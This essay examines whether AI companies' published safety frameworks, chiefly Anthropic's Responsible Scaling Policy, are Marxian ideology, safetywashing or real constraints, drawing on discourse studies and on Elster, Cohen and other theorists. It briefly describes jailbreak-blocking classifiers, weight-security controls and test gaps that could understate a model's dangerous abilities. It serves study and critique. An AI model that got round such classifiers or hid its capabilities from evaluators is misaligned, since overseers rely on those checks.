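The fullest evidence on the companies' texts comes from De and colleagues. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots are widely used, and searched each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability or mitigation. They collected the top 25 results for each company, excluding marketing, duplicates and material by outside authors. The 75 documents, gathered by July 2025, comprised 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

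The study used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how wording gives some people authority and leaves others out. One researcher drafted a set of codes (labels for recurring themes, such as "Developer Responsibility" or "Cautious Innovation"). A second researcher helped revise them, and both tested them independently on randomly chosen documents. The first researcher then coded all 75 documents.

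De and colleagues found that the companies described responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society. Google, for example, asked governments for guidance and warned that users might trust a system too much. The companies were much vaguer about accountability, meaning the duty to explain and answer for harm that has already happened. Google wrote about helping to shape accountability but didn't say who would face the consequences when a model hurt someone.

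The companies also asked for limited regulation. In one document, Anthropic urged governments to act promptly and to keep the rules "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments not to change liability law until research had shown that existing law was failing. On the ideology reading, such statements let a company appear to be the public's partner while it keeps control of important decisions.

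Anthropic's comparisons with other industries may have a similar effect. The company likened the testing of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. Government inspectors in those industries can stop an operator, but the outside reviewers in Anthropic's framework can only criticise.

Google also wrote that leaving some especially consequential uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret even this as strengthening Google's authority, because it treats such uses as exceptions. This weakens their study's support for the argument, because if both resisting and inviting outside control count as claims to authority, it is hard to see what Google could have written that would count against their interpretation. Their evidence that the documents are vague about accountability is stronger, since anyone can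 check it in the text. But that vagueness may be partly innocent, because courts and legislatures ultimately decide who pays for harm.

### "Safety" and "ethics" at OpenAI

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined whether OpenAI's vocabulary had narrowed. They collected 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and reviewed 180 research publications that its staff wrote or co-wrote. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted how often each concept appeared per year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the articles that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

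Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8 per cent, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those contained it just once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared because it was part of his previous job title. In 2024, OpenAI's articles contained "ethics" 7 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety", only 7 contained the word "ethics" in the text.

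About 17 per cent of the research publications mentioned ethics, and two of the three with the most mentions had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers and partners expect such language. On the website, by contrast, topics such as governance, security and transparency clustered around safety.

These results fit the claim that safety has become the general heading for everything the public might worry about. But a company can discuss fairness or unemployment without using the word "ethics", so the counts do not show that OpenAI ignored those subjects. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found "significant ethics washing", but OpenAI hardly used the language of ethics, so the accusation would make more sense if it were about the word "safety". To support the accusation, they would need to compare OpenAI's statements with its practices, which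 they leave to future research.

### From ethics washing to safetywashing

"Ethics washing" is an accusation that a company uses the language of ethics to improve its reputation while carrying on as before. Critics named it after greenwashing, which means making misleading claims about a company's environmental record. Steinhoff traces the accusation to the scandals that began around 2016, including the use of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and Google's secret work on military drones. AI companies responded by publishing ethical principles, and by early 2020 there were 167 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide. Some critics thought the companies' aim was to avoid binding laws. Steinhoff also cites a survey of 211 software companies, which found that the guidelines had no notable effect on practice.

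Critics soon extended the accusation to universities. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy from university ethics labs. The labs' role resembles that of the "ideologists" in *The German Ideology*. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, says AI ethics distracts from legal regulation and treats the technology as a fait accompli.

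Safetywashing is the safety version of ethics washing. A company does it by presenting its products or research as safer, or more concerned with safety, than they are. Lazar and Nelson (2023) gave one reason for suspicion in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noting that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. That same year, mentions of "safe" and "safety" on OpenAI's website rose from 64 to 384.

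Both accusations are about a gap between words and conduct, and critics can support them by exposing it. Ideology in Marx's sense doesn't require such a gap. A company could keep every promise in its framework, and so be innocent of safetywashing, while the framework still misled people about what "safe" covers. A dishonest safety claim that nobody believes is safetywashing but not ideology, because it does nothing to stabilise the economic order.

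### Who has made this argument

Nobody appears to have published the argument that AI companies' safety frameworks are ideology in Marx's sense. The closest match is &&&'s *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), an essay in an online magazine. It draws on *The German Ideology*, but it criticizes academic AI ethics rather than company frameworks. The essay proposes two tests for any ethical question about technology: whether it takes capitalism for granted, and whether it would lose its point if society as a whole owned the means of production. It gives the example of hiring software, arguing that making the software fairer would not change the competition for wages, and that without this competition the problem would not arise in its present form. The essay also objects to the aim of aligning AI with "human values", arguing that this assumes a single human interest where there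 are opposed classes.

The two tests give different answers when applied to the safety frameworks. The frameworks are written on the assumption that private companies will build and sell the models. But a publicly owned model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous, and its owners would still need to test it and restrict access. The ideology reading is therefore more plausible as a claim about who applies the thresholds and what a finding of safety permits than as a claim that capitalism produces the dangers.

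Other writers apply Marx's ideas to different subjects. *Propaganda is all you need* (2024) applies the idea of a dominant ideology to the political leanings of language models, and *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) applies ideology critique to AI-generated culture. In *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), Ciurria accuses philosophers of using the language of ethics to whitewash capitalist projects. Steinhoff uses Marx's theory of capital, rather than his theory of ideology, to argue that AI ethics gives large technology companies useful research by people they do not employ.

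Barkett, De and colleagues, and Wilfley and colleagues all study discourse, meaning how people write and talk about a subject. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) also studies discourse, but its material is closer to the frameworks, because its fourteen texts by technology executives and investors include Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone arguing that the frameworks are ideology has to combine Marx's theory with evidence that these researchers gathered for other purposes.

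### The gap between a text and its readers

The main objection to this evidence is that analysing a text shows how it is written, but not whether readers believed it or why it exists. The researchers accept the point about readers. Barkett describes the two essays as attempts to shape a shared vision of the future, and says that finding out whether they succeeded would require different methods. De and colleagues suggest interviews, surveys and experiments with readers. Steinhoff cites research on greenwashing which suggests that its intended audiences are not easily fooled, and this is some reason to expect that safety commitments also fail to persuade.

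Why the documents exist matters just as much, since Marx's theory makes a claim about causes. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have good reasons to sound different, yet their leaders wrote essays with the same underlying structure. Barkett infers from this that the similarity comes at least partly from the position the two companies share, but accepts that imitation, coordination or market pressure could explain some of it. Altman and Amodei may also have held similar beliefs about the technology, and two essays are too few to separate these explanations.

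The objection does not refute the claims about content. A reader can establish that a framework omits ownership and labour, or that it sets conditions for continuing without addressing whether to continue. Such a document could mislead people, but whether it does depends on what they conclude from it. De and colleagues offer a hint of this effect when they report that European leaders have repeated the companies' talking points and that American regulators have echoed the industry's concern with long-term risks. Those officials may have learned their views from the companies, but they may also have reached them by looking at the same evidence or by listening to researchers with no commercial interest.

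## The case that safety commitments are real constraints

Defenders of safety frameworks point first to their effects inside the company. They say a published promise helps safety staff prevail when other teams would rather release the product, and also puts pressure on rivals to make similar promises. Anthropic has explained this reasoning in the most detail, but it has also assessed its own results, so much of the defence rests on one company's account of itself.

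### Four ways a promise is supposed to work

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it published the "theory of change" behind the original, its account of how the policy was supposed to reduce risk. It had hoped the policy would put pressure on its own staff, lead rivals to imitate it, build agreement about the dangers, and eventually prompt governments to act.

Anthropic calls the pressure its safety policy puts on staff a "forcing function". If the policy forbids launching a model until certain safeguards exist, everyone who wants the launch also needs the safeguards. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He doesn't think a commitment has to be unbreakable. Falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing, and he expects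 companies to work hard to avoid that.

Karnofsky's example is the effort to stop people tricking a model into helping with weapons. Engineers have to build filters into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters block, and decide who gets an exemption. Partners who sell the model on their own platforms have to run the same filters. These people have different managers and priorities, and they disagree about what is dangerous. The policy gives them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer meets them regularly to keep the work on track.

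Anthropic calls imitation by rivals a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards instead of cutting them to save time and money. Karnofsky used to think companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and expected that wording to improve their behaviour. He now puts more weight on employees who believe in the policy and do useful things in its spirit, which other companies may then feel pressure to match.

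When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would add its own safeguards, and it also hoped to use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need governments later, because the most dangerous models would require protections that no company could build alone. Karnofsky adds that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, and that they find it easier to require something a company already does. Even a modest voluntary safeguard can therefore make it easier to pass a law.

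None of these effects requires a company to stop building AI. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, but many people had understood Anthropic's policy differently. One commenter on his post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause. Karnofsky thought this corrected a design flaw, but some of his readers thought it broke a promise.

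### Anthropic's verdict on its own theory

Anthropic judged that its policy had worked as a forcing function, because it had led the company to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also judged that the race to the top had succeeded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, some companies built similar filters, and several governments began to require frameworks by law.

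The timing is consistent with imitation, but METR was promoting the same idea, and all three companies faced the same public worries about AI. Companies can also copy a retreat, and GovAI feared that others would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that Anthropic could persuade the industry to adopt recommendations it would not follow alone, and compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat.

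The capability thresholds mostly failed to serve as shared warnings. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed one. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

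A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had sounded more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI might be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The two statements are compatible because both leave the size of the risk open. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution despite this uncertainty, but it could hardly use the same evidence to convince a sceptical rival or government.

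Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. This left the company with rules for future models that it did not expect to be able to meet. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

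Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is difficult but achievable. The filters fit that description. The information security rules fit it less well, because staff disagreed about what they required. One interpretation was achievable but unambitious, and the other was ambitious but, in his view, not reasonably achievable.

He also says companies should aim for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", because burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash. Like Steinhoff, he accepts that business pressures limit what a company will spend on safety, but he thinks the company can do a lot of good within that limit.

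### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

The defenders' main example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025 as its first model with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that reached its lowest weapons threshold, which then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025), the policy also required them for any model the company had not yet shown to be well below that threshold, so the burden of proof was on the company that wanted to sell the model.

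Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution while it continued testing.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the two parts of the rule. The first required the product to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. To show this, Anthropic had to map the likely forms of misuse, build several layers of defence, let testers attack them, monitor the results and repair any breach quickly. The second required Anthropic to protect the model's weights from most thieves, including criminal gangs and terrorists, but not from governments that targeted the company specifically.

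Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers to prevent misuse. These are separate language models that read questions and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Staff described which uses were prohibited, borderline or clearly acceptable, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were meant to defeat "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic was less concerned about a single leaked fact, because its experts thought AI would mostly help an attacker through repeated questions over a long period. The company also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and searched public forums and black markets for others.

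Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to prevent theft of its model weights. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another, which Anthropic considers more unusual, limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. The weights are so large that copying them at a low speed would take a long time, giving the company more chance to notice a theft.

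The known costs are moderate. Under the rule, 5 to 10 per cent of employees were expected to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent, counting related roles. Amodei wrote that the classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, which reduces the company's profit margins. He worries that other companies, which are not obliged to keep such classifiers, could cut their costs by removing them. The classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic called the overall costs "reasonable" but gave no figure for lost sales or for any delay to the launch.

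Whether the policy restrained Anthropic depends on what the company would have done without it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made these uses of its models so hard to unlock without something very much like the policy. He was in a good position to know, although he also had reason to think well of a project that had been his main job. Still, he says he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. Other companies built similar filters, which may mean that Anthropic's policy influenced them or that Anthropic would have built its own filters anyway.

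Anthropic also narrowed its security requirement on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the company had to guard against. The new text excluded all insiders working for a foreign state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. This reason is plausible, but the timing makes it harder to cite the launch as a case of a company meeting a standard it had fixed in advance.

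### Why not stop alone?

The company could afford all these safeguards. If no available safeguard made a model safe enough, restraint would mean not building or releasing it. Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do. It defends this by appealing to a collective action problem, in which nobody can get a good result by acting alone.

The argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will "set the pace", the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism in 2026 that stopping the company's training of models "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic concedes in its policy that the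 situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

Some dangers depend more than others on what other developers do. A terrorist would look for the least protected model, so one company's caution may achieve little if a rival sells an equally capable model without safeguards. But Anthropic can remove the danger that its own model will sabotage its work, or that someone will steal the model, by not building it.

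The argument also assumes that rivals are close behind and would carry on. Outsiders can check this by comparing models and watching what companies do. Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". Karnofsky is confident that some companies near the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity, but declined to name them. Anthropic's pause of 30 November lets outsiders see how rivals respond, although it covers only the general release of new advanced models.

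It is harder to check whether a company that stops would lose influence. Karnofsky thinks the leader in a race is often the most credible person to propose a draw. He expects that, in the current political climate, a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that stopping could instead be a convincing sign of danger, and that it may be right in some future situation. But he objects to promising it in advance, because he doubts anyone can specify the right conditions.

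The remaining two premises depend on how the developer sees itself. One is that it is more careful than its rivals and will remain so. Outsiders can compare safeguards, but they cannot observe how a company will behave under pressure it has not yet faced. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that caution is not a permanent trait, and that people should stop calling a company careful if it speeds up to match a careless one. The other premise is that the good a company does at the frontier outweighs the harm it does by making the race faster. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's leaders have to judge this while they stand to gain financially from the company's success. Marx would have expected them to find the argument convincing, which is a reason to examine it closely but doesn't make it false.

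If Anthropic sincerely believes the argument, it should be willing to stop when the reason for continuing disappears. Its policy contains two promises of this kind, which apply once its models can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all the relevant competitors can already make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic would decide whether either condition holds, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. Karnofsky describes these promises as signals of intention and doesn't expect them to solve the problem.

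A company that blames a lack of coordination should also argue for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. The company has supported laws that make developers disclose risks, and Amodei calls legislation "the only solution" to the danger of AI systems acting against human wishes. But in the same essay he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Another of Karnofsky's commenters complained that companies treat political will as something outside their control, when their own statements help to shape it. More recently, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of public safety goals, promised proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could target the pace of AI development, or an explanation if the company decided not to publish any.

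### Owning up in public

Propaganda usually hides failures, but Anthropic publishes many of its own. Its policy requires it to report when it misses a safety goal and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models add to the same danger. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could have made the model look less dangerous than it was. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

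Anthropic keeps a public archive of the goals it has completed, changed or abandoned. According to *Previous goals* (2026), the company moved the deadline for a study of extreme security measures from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on other security improvements. In October it retired a goal on checking that Claude behaves as intended, and admitted that it had tested its own safety arguments, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It also reported successes, including finishing an automated jailbreak-finding system almost three months early.

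These disclosures have persuaded at least one critic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says he was sceptical of Anthropic's regular reports on its models' risks until he saw how much they contained. He found some of the information in the August edition "rather alarming", and noted that the company did not have to disclose it. His favourable verdict assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst information.

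The admissions are evidence against the claim that frameworks hide danger, but weaker evidence against the claim that frameworks make danger seem acceptable. Readers who see a company admit that a study was late may conclude that it would also admit to something serious, and so trust its decision to release a model. The admission may reassure them more than a spotless record, which they would be unlikely to believe.

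The admissions may also do the company little harm. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and can retire a goal it has not fully met. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the company promises to make a good argument for each release but also decides what counts as one. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that voluntary disclosure doesn't stop a company from training and selling more powerful models.

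This reply has the same weakness as De and colleagues' reading of Google. If concealment and candour both count as reassurance, nothing the company does could count against the charge of ideology. Critics need evidence that the admissions make readers more willing to accept deployment. It would also help to separate admissions by how much they could harm the developer, since evidence that a model is dangerous gives people a reason to oppose its release, and news of a postponed study usually doesn't.

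Karnofsky's defence of the 2026 rewrite shows how candour and restraint can conflict. Under the old policy, if staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have needed safeguards that it could not realistically build in time. Staff were therefore under pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky expects them to find it easier to be honest now that the consequences are milder. But the milder consequences also mean that Anthropic no longer has to stop when staff frankly conclude that a model is dangerous, unless one of its two promises about competitors applies.

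## Doubts about ideology as an explanation, and rival explanations

Some critics of Marx argue that he moves too quickly from a belief's effects to the reasons people hold it. A belief may help keep an unequal society stable, and a safety framework may help a company sell its models, without either existing for that reason. Other critics doubt that unequal societies need false beliefs to remain stable.

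### From a useful effect to a cause

Jon Elster set out the first criticism in "Belief, Bias and Ideology" (1982), reprinted in Eagleton's anthology *Ideology* (1994). Elster wanted to keep Marx's idea that people's place in society affects what they believe, but he insisted on an explanation of how this happens in individual minds. He traced irrational beliefs to two sources, mistakes in reasoning and the influence of wishes.

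Neither source reliably produces beliefs that serve anyone's interests. An employee who badly wants a promotion may become convinced that it is coming, act overconfidently and lose it. Other mistakes do suit the powerful. Elster cites the historian Paul Veyne's account of dependent people in the ancient world. Each of them relied on a master for food and security and would have been worse off without him, so they concluded that a society without masters would be intolerable, although what was true of one person did not follow for everybody. This conclusion suited the masters, but the dependants could reach it on their own.

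The argument that an AI company would achieve nothing by pausing alone could mislead people in the same way, if they took it to mean that all the companies would achieve nothing by pausing together. This mistake benefits the companies, but anyone who looks at the industry from one company's position could make it without being prompted.

Two early readers of the essay objected that a ruling class that controls education could correct such mistakes and chooses not to. Elster replied that this might make the rulers blameworthy without making them the cause, that a failure to act does not normally cause anything, and that the rulers may share the belief. His point about inaction is weak when applied to a company that chooses every word of its framework and could easily add a sentence about what "safe" leaves out. But his last point is a difficulty for anyone who thinks AI executives are exploiting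 a misunderstanding, because the executives may share it.

Elster accepted that a belief can persist because it serves an interest, provided that someone can show how the interest sustains it. Evidence often fails to settle disputes between social theories, so the people who pay for research may settle them instead. He mentions a contest between French and Italian schools of criminology, both essentially worthless as science. The Italian school lost because it was too deterministic for judges and prison experts, who needed criminals to have some free will for punishment to make sense.

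The philosopher G. A. Cohen had defended Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations. In *Réplica a "marxismo funcionalismo y teoría de juegos" de Elster*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 reply, Cohen (1986) argued that Elster was asking for too much. He pointed out that a functional explanation accounts for an event by the fact that, in the situation, it would have a certain effect, so the effect is not put before the cause. If E is the kind of event to be explained and F is its effect, the form is (E → F) → E, meaning that E occurs when it would bring about F.

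Cohen agreed that a useful effect is not enough to show that something exists because it is useful, but he thought investigators could find the missing evidence in two ways. He imagined that he and Elster dine at a country house and the next morning find a fellow guest dead, apparently from something he ate. They could open the body and look for poison, which is like looking for a mechanism, or they could find out what all the guests ate and which of them fell ill. Cohen thought naturalists before Darwin had the second kind of evidence. They had seen so many useful features in plants and animals that they could justifiably believe the features existed because they were useful, although nobody yet knew how.

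Elster objected that some third factor might produce both the belief and the conditions that make it useful. Cohen replied that ordinary causal claims face the same problem and that investigators have tests for it. Elster doubted that such tests could work without knowledge of the mechanism.

### The dispute applied to a mill town

Suppose most workers in a mill town believe the mill would close if they formed a union. The belief saves the owner money by stopping them from organising. Elster would ask how they came to believe it. Perhaps a mill in the next valley closed after a strike. The workers are then reasoning from evidence, and the owner is merely lucky. Or perhaps the owner dismisses anyone who disputes the belief and pays for a newspaper that repeats it. In that case, the benefit to the owner helps explain why the belief lasts.

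Cohen would let an investigator start by comparing many towns. If the belief is common wherever it would protect an owner, and rare where the workers own the mill, its usefulness probably helps explain why people hold it. But the comparison can mislead when an industry is declining. Frequent closures give workers a reason to fear closure, and low profits give owners a stronger reason to hold down wages. The decline would make the belief both common and useful, and its usefulness would not explain why it is common. The investigator would need to compare towns with similar numbers of closures. Cohen's method can work, but it needs many cases, and some idea of the possible mechanisms helps in choosing them.

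There are very few safety frameworks, and the companies that publish them watch and imitate each other. A critic who says the frameworks exist because they reassure people will therefore have to find a mechanism, as Elster demanded.

Van Parijs (1986), in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, accepted that demand and proposed reinforcement, a form of trial and error. People try a practice, notice, however vaguely, whether the results satisfy them, and keep changing it until they do, without anyone having to plan the outcome. A company could arrive at a reassuring framework this way if it kept the wording that pleased customers and officials and rewrote whatever caused trouble. Because the process may stop as soon as the results are good enough, it can explain why very bad arrangements disappear but not why the company would end up with the one that suits it best. The explanation also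 works less well for whole societies, which rarely get to try a new economic system.

Reinforcement might explain why companies write reassuring documents, but not why anyone believes them. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, finds the same gap in Marx's account of ruling ideas. A class that controls the presses can publish its ideas, but somebody still has to persuade the readers. Baumann remarks that an absolute monarch may have power over the court musicians without ruling them musically. Baumann thinks psychology could explain why rulers believe they serve the common interest, since people's interests often bias their view of society, but this would not explain how the rulers' illusion keeps everyone else obedient.

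### Whether stability needs false beliefs

Michael Rosen, a political philosopher, attacked the theory more broadly in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996). He questioned the assumption that unequal societies are systems that somehow generate the beliefs they need to survive. Even if false beliefs are common and some help rulers, this does not show that societies produce them for that purpose. Rosen also denied that when an unjust society survives, this is by itself evidence that its members are under an illusion, because people who see the injustice clearly may still be unable to act together against it.

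In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner used historical evidence to argue that dominant beliefs mainly helped unite the dominant class. They argued that medieval peasants were only loosely attached to the Church's official teaching. The landowning class had more use for it, because religious rules on marriage and legitimacy helped keep estates within families. They found that the individualism of early capitalist employers likewise had little hold on their workers. Schools and mass media later gave the ruling class better means of spreading its ideas, but by then those ideas had become less coherent.

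The evidence about peasants is partly indirect, because few of them left written records of their views. But the conclusion fits Marx and Engels's own remark that German workers had long since lost the religious and philosophical notions of the intellectuals. If it also applies to AI, the important audience for a safety framework would be executives, investors, officials and the company's own staff. The charge of ideology could then still hold even if surveys showed that the general public had never heard of the frameworks, but it would be a claim about far fewer people.

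Marx did not think social stability depended on belief alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other factors his account could include besides force: the daily pressure to earn a living, doubts about whether any alternative would work, fear of what people would lose through radical change, and the difficulty of organising resistance. Each has a counterpart in AI. An office worker may use a chatbot because her employer requires it, and a researcher may help build a model because he needs the salary. Neither has to believe the developer's safeguards are adequate. Doubts about alternatives are harder to classify, because they are ideological if people hold them for bad reasons but realistic if no better arrangement is available.

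The philosopher Joseph Heath developed the point about organising into a general alternative to ideology as an explanation. As *Ideology critique and game theory* reports, Heath and Rosen both argued that many bad arrangements persist because of collective action problems, though critics are tempted to blame illusions. Suppose, for example, that each of 1,000 workers will gain $5,000 if a strike succeeds, whether or not they join it, and that each striker loses $500 in pay. A worker who cares only about money should join only if her participation raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, because a 10% chance of $5,000 is worth $500. One worker rarely makes that much difference in such a large workforce, so all 1,000 could understand their situation perfectly and still not strike.

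If this is the obstacle, exposing illusions will not remove it. The philosopher Kirun Sankaran, whom the same paper discusses, has argued that exposing them achieves little even where ideology does play a part. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody has enough reason to change course while everyone else carries on, so people have to change together. Anthropic gives this kind of reason for not stopping alone.

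A collective action problem explains why people put up with an arrangement, but not why they would approve of it. Workers who keep working only because a strike would fail should be resentful, and would be unlikely to call their wages fair. If people sincerely think that a company has earned the right to release a dangerous model, the difficulty of organising against it does not explain their opinion. Ideology and collective action problems can also combine, since someone who wrongly believes that nobody else wants a slower pace has less reason to organise.

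### How the defenders answer

A familiar objection to the theory is that tracing a belief to a bad motive does not show that it is false. Elster illustrates this with the economist Thomas Malthus, who believed that economic growth required consumption by people who produced nothing. John Maynard Keynes thought Malthus had good economic reasons for this belief, while Marx thought Malthus wanted to justify the unproductive classes, to which he belonged. Marx could have been right about the motive even if Malthus was right about the economy.

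In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways an ideological belief can be faulty. In Eagleton's summary, the belief may be untrue, it may be true but help to maintain an unjust power, or it may spring from a discreditable motive that the believers are unaware of. Geuss accepted that a bad origin does not make a belief false, but he drew attention to beliefs that people could keep only while they did not know why they held them. Someone who gives up such a belief after learning its origin commits no fallacy, because he is following his own standards.

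Evidence about a claim's origin can remove a reason for believing it. Suppose a company would announce that its model was safe whatever its tests had shown. Learning this does not show that the model is dangerous, but the announcement should no longer change anyone's estimate of the danger, because it was equally likely whether or not the model was safe. An announcement is evidence of safety only if P(announcement | safe) is greater than P(announcement | unsafe). Readers would have to look for better reasons to believe that the model is safe.

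Tommie Shelby, in a 2003 article on racism, defined ideology by a defect in people's thinking and that defect's role in maintaining oppression. He chose the vague term "cognitive defect" because "false" would not cover every case. Haslanger, a philosopher with her own theory of ideology, interprets such defects as beliefs without good grounds and errors of inference, such as hasty generalisation, equivocation and false dichotomy. Readers of a safety framework would equivocate if they took "safe enough with respect to a few catastrophes" to mean "safe". They would fall for a false dichotomy if they thought the only choice was between a careful company and a careless one. Researchers could look for both errors without knowing why the framework exists. This approach avoids much of Elster's objection but gives up Marx's ambition to explain why the belief spread.

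Sally Haslanger departs further from Marx in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*. She locates ideology in the shared meanings that let people coordinate their behaviour, rather than in beliefs, and counts those meanings as ideological when they hide something of value or organise people unjustly. People who privately doubt a safety report may still treat it as the normal step before a release, and ask only whether the company has published one. This is a good answer to Abercrombie, Hill and Turner, because a practice can support an unequal order even when few people believe in it. But it brings ideology close to Heath's collective action problems, since anyone who drops a shared practice alone may end up worse off. On her account, as on McCarney's reading of Marx, a company cannot rebut the charge of ideology by showing that its report is accurate.

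### Four explanations without Marx

Deliberate deception is the simplest alternative. In 1954 American tobacco companies published a statement promising to put people's health before every other business consideration. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had known about the dangers of smoking and deceived the public for decades. The evidence included their internal documents, and similar documents would be the best evidence against an AI developer. The plan to deceive supplies the mechanism that Elster wanted. Van Parijs notes that Marxist pamphlets often suggest such a plot, and that academic Marxists avoid the idea even though it poses no problem of method. Deliberate deception is incompatible with ideology in Engels's sense, because the deceivers know their real motives. They must also disguise their interest, because people tend to reject arguments that too obviously serve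 the speaker. Elster mentions an 1857 defence of American slavery that may have harmed the slaveholders' cause.

Costly signalling allows a commitment to be both profitable and informative. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain how employers could learn about a worker's ability from education, even if that education taught the worker nothing useful. Education could serve as a signal because studying was harder for less able people. Suppose that customers will pay an extra $10 million to a developer they consider careful, and that passing a demanding outside inspection costs a careful developer $4 million and a careless one $15 million. Only the careful developer gains by taking the inspection, so passing it is good evidence of care. If passing cost the careless developer $6 million, both would gain by taking it, and customers would learn nothing from the result.

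According to signalling theory, a commitment that brings in business is not necessarily empty, but a published promise proves little when anyone can write one. Anthropic's filters are a less clear signal than their expense suggests, because a careless company could run similar filters for similar money. The filters may still reduce the danger, whatever they reveal about the company's character.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a third explanation in a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They argued that organisations adopt procedures because other people regard them as proper, which brings legitimacy and resources even if the procedures do not improve the work. When procedures would interfere with the work, organisations keep them separate from it and avoid close inspection. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of schools, which carefully check teachers'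 qualifications but seldom check the teaching. An AI developer might similarly appoint a safety committee and publish its reports while engineers carried on as before.

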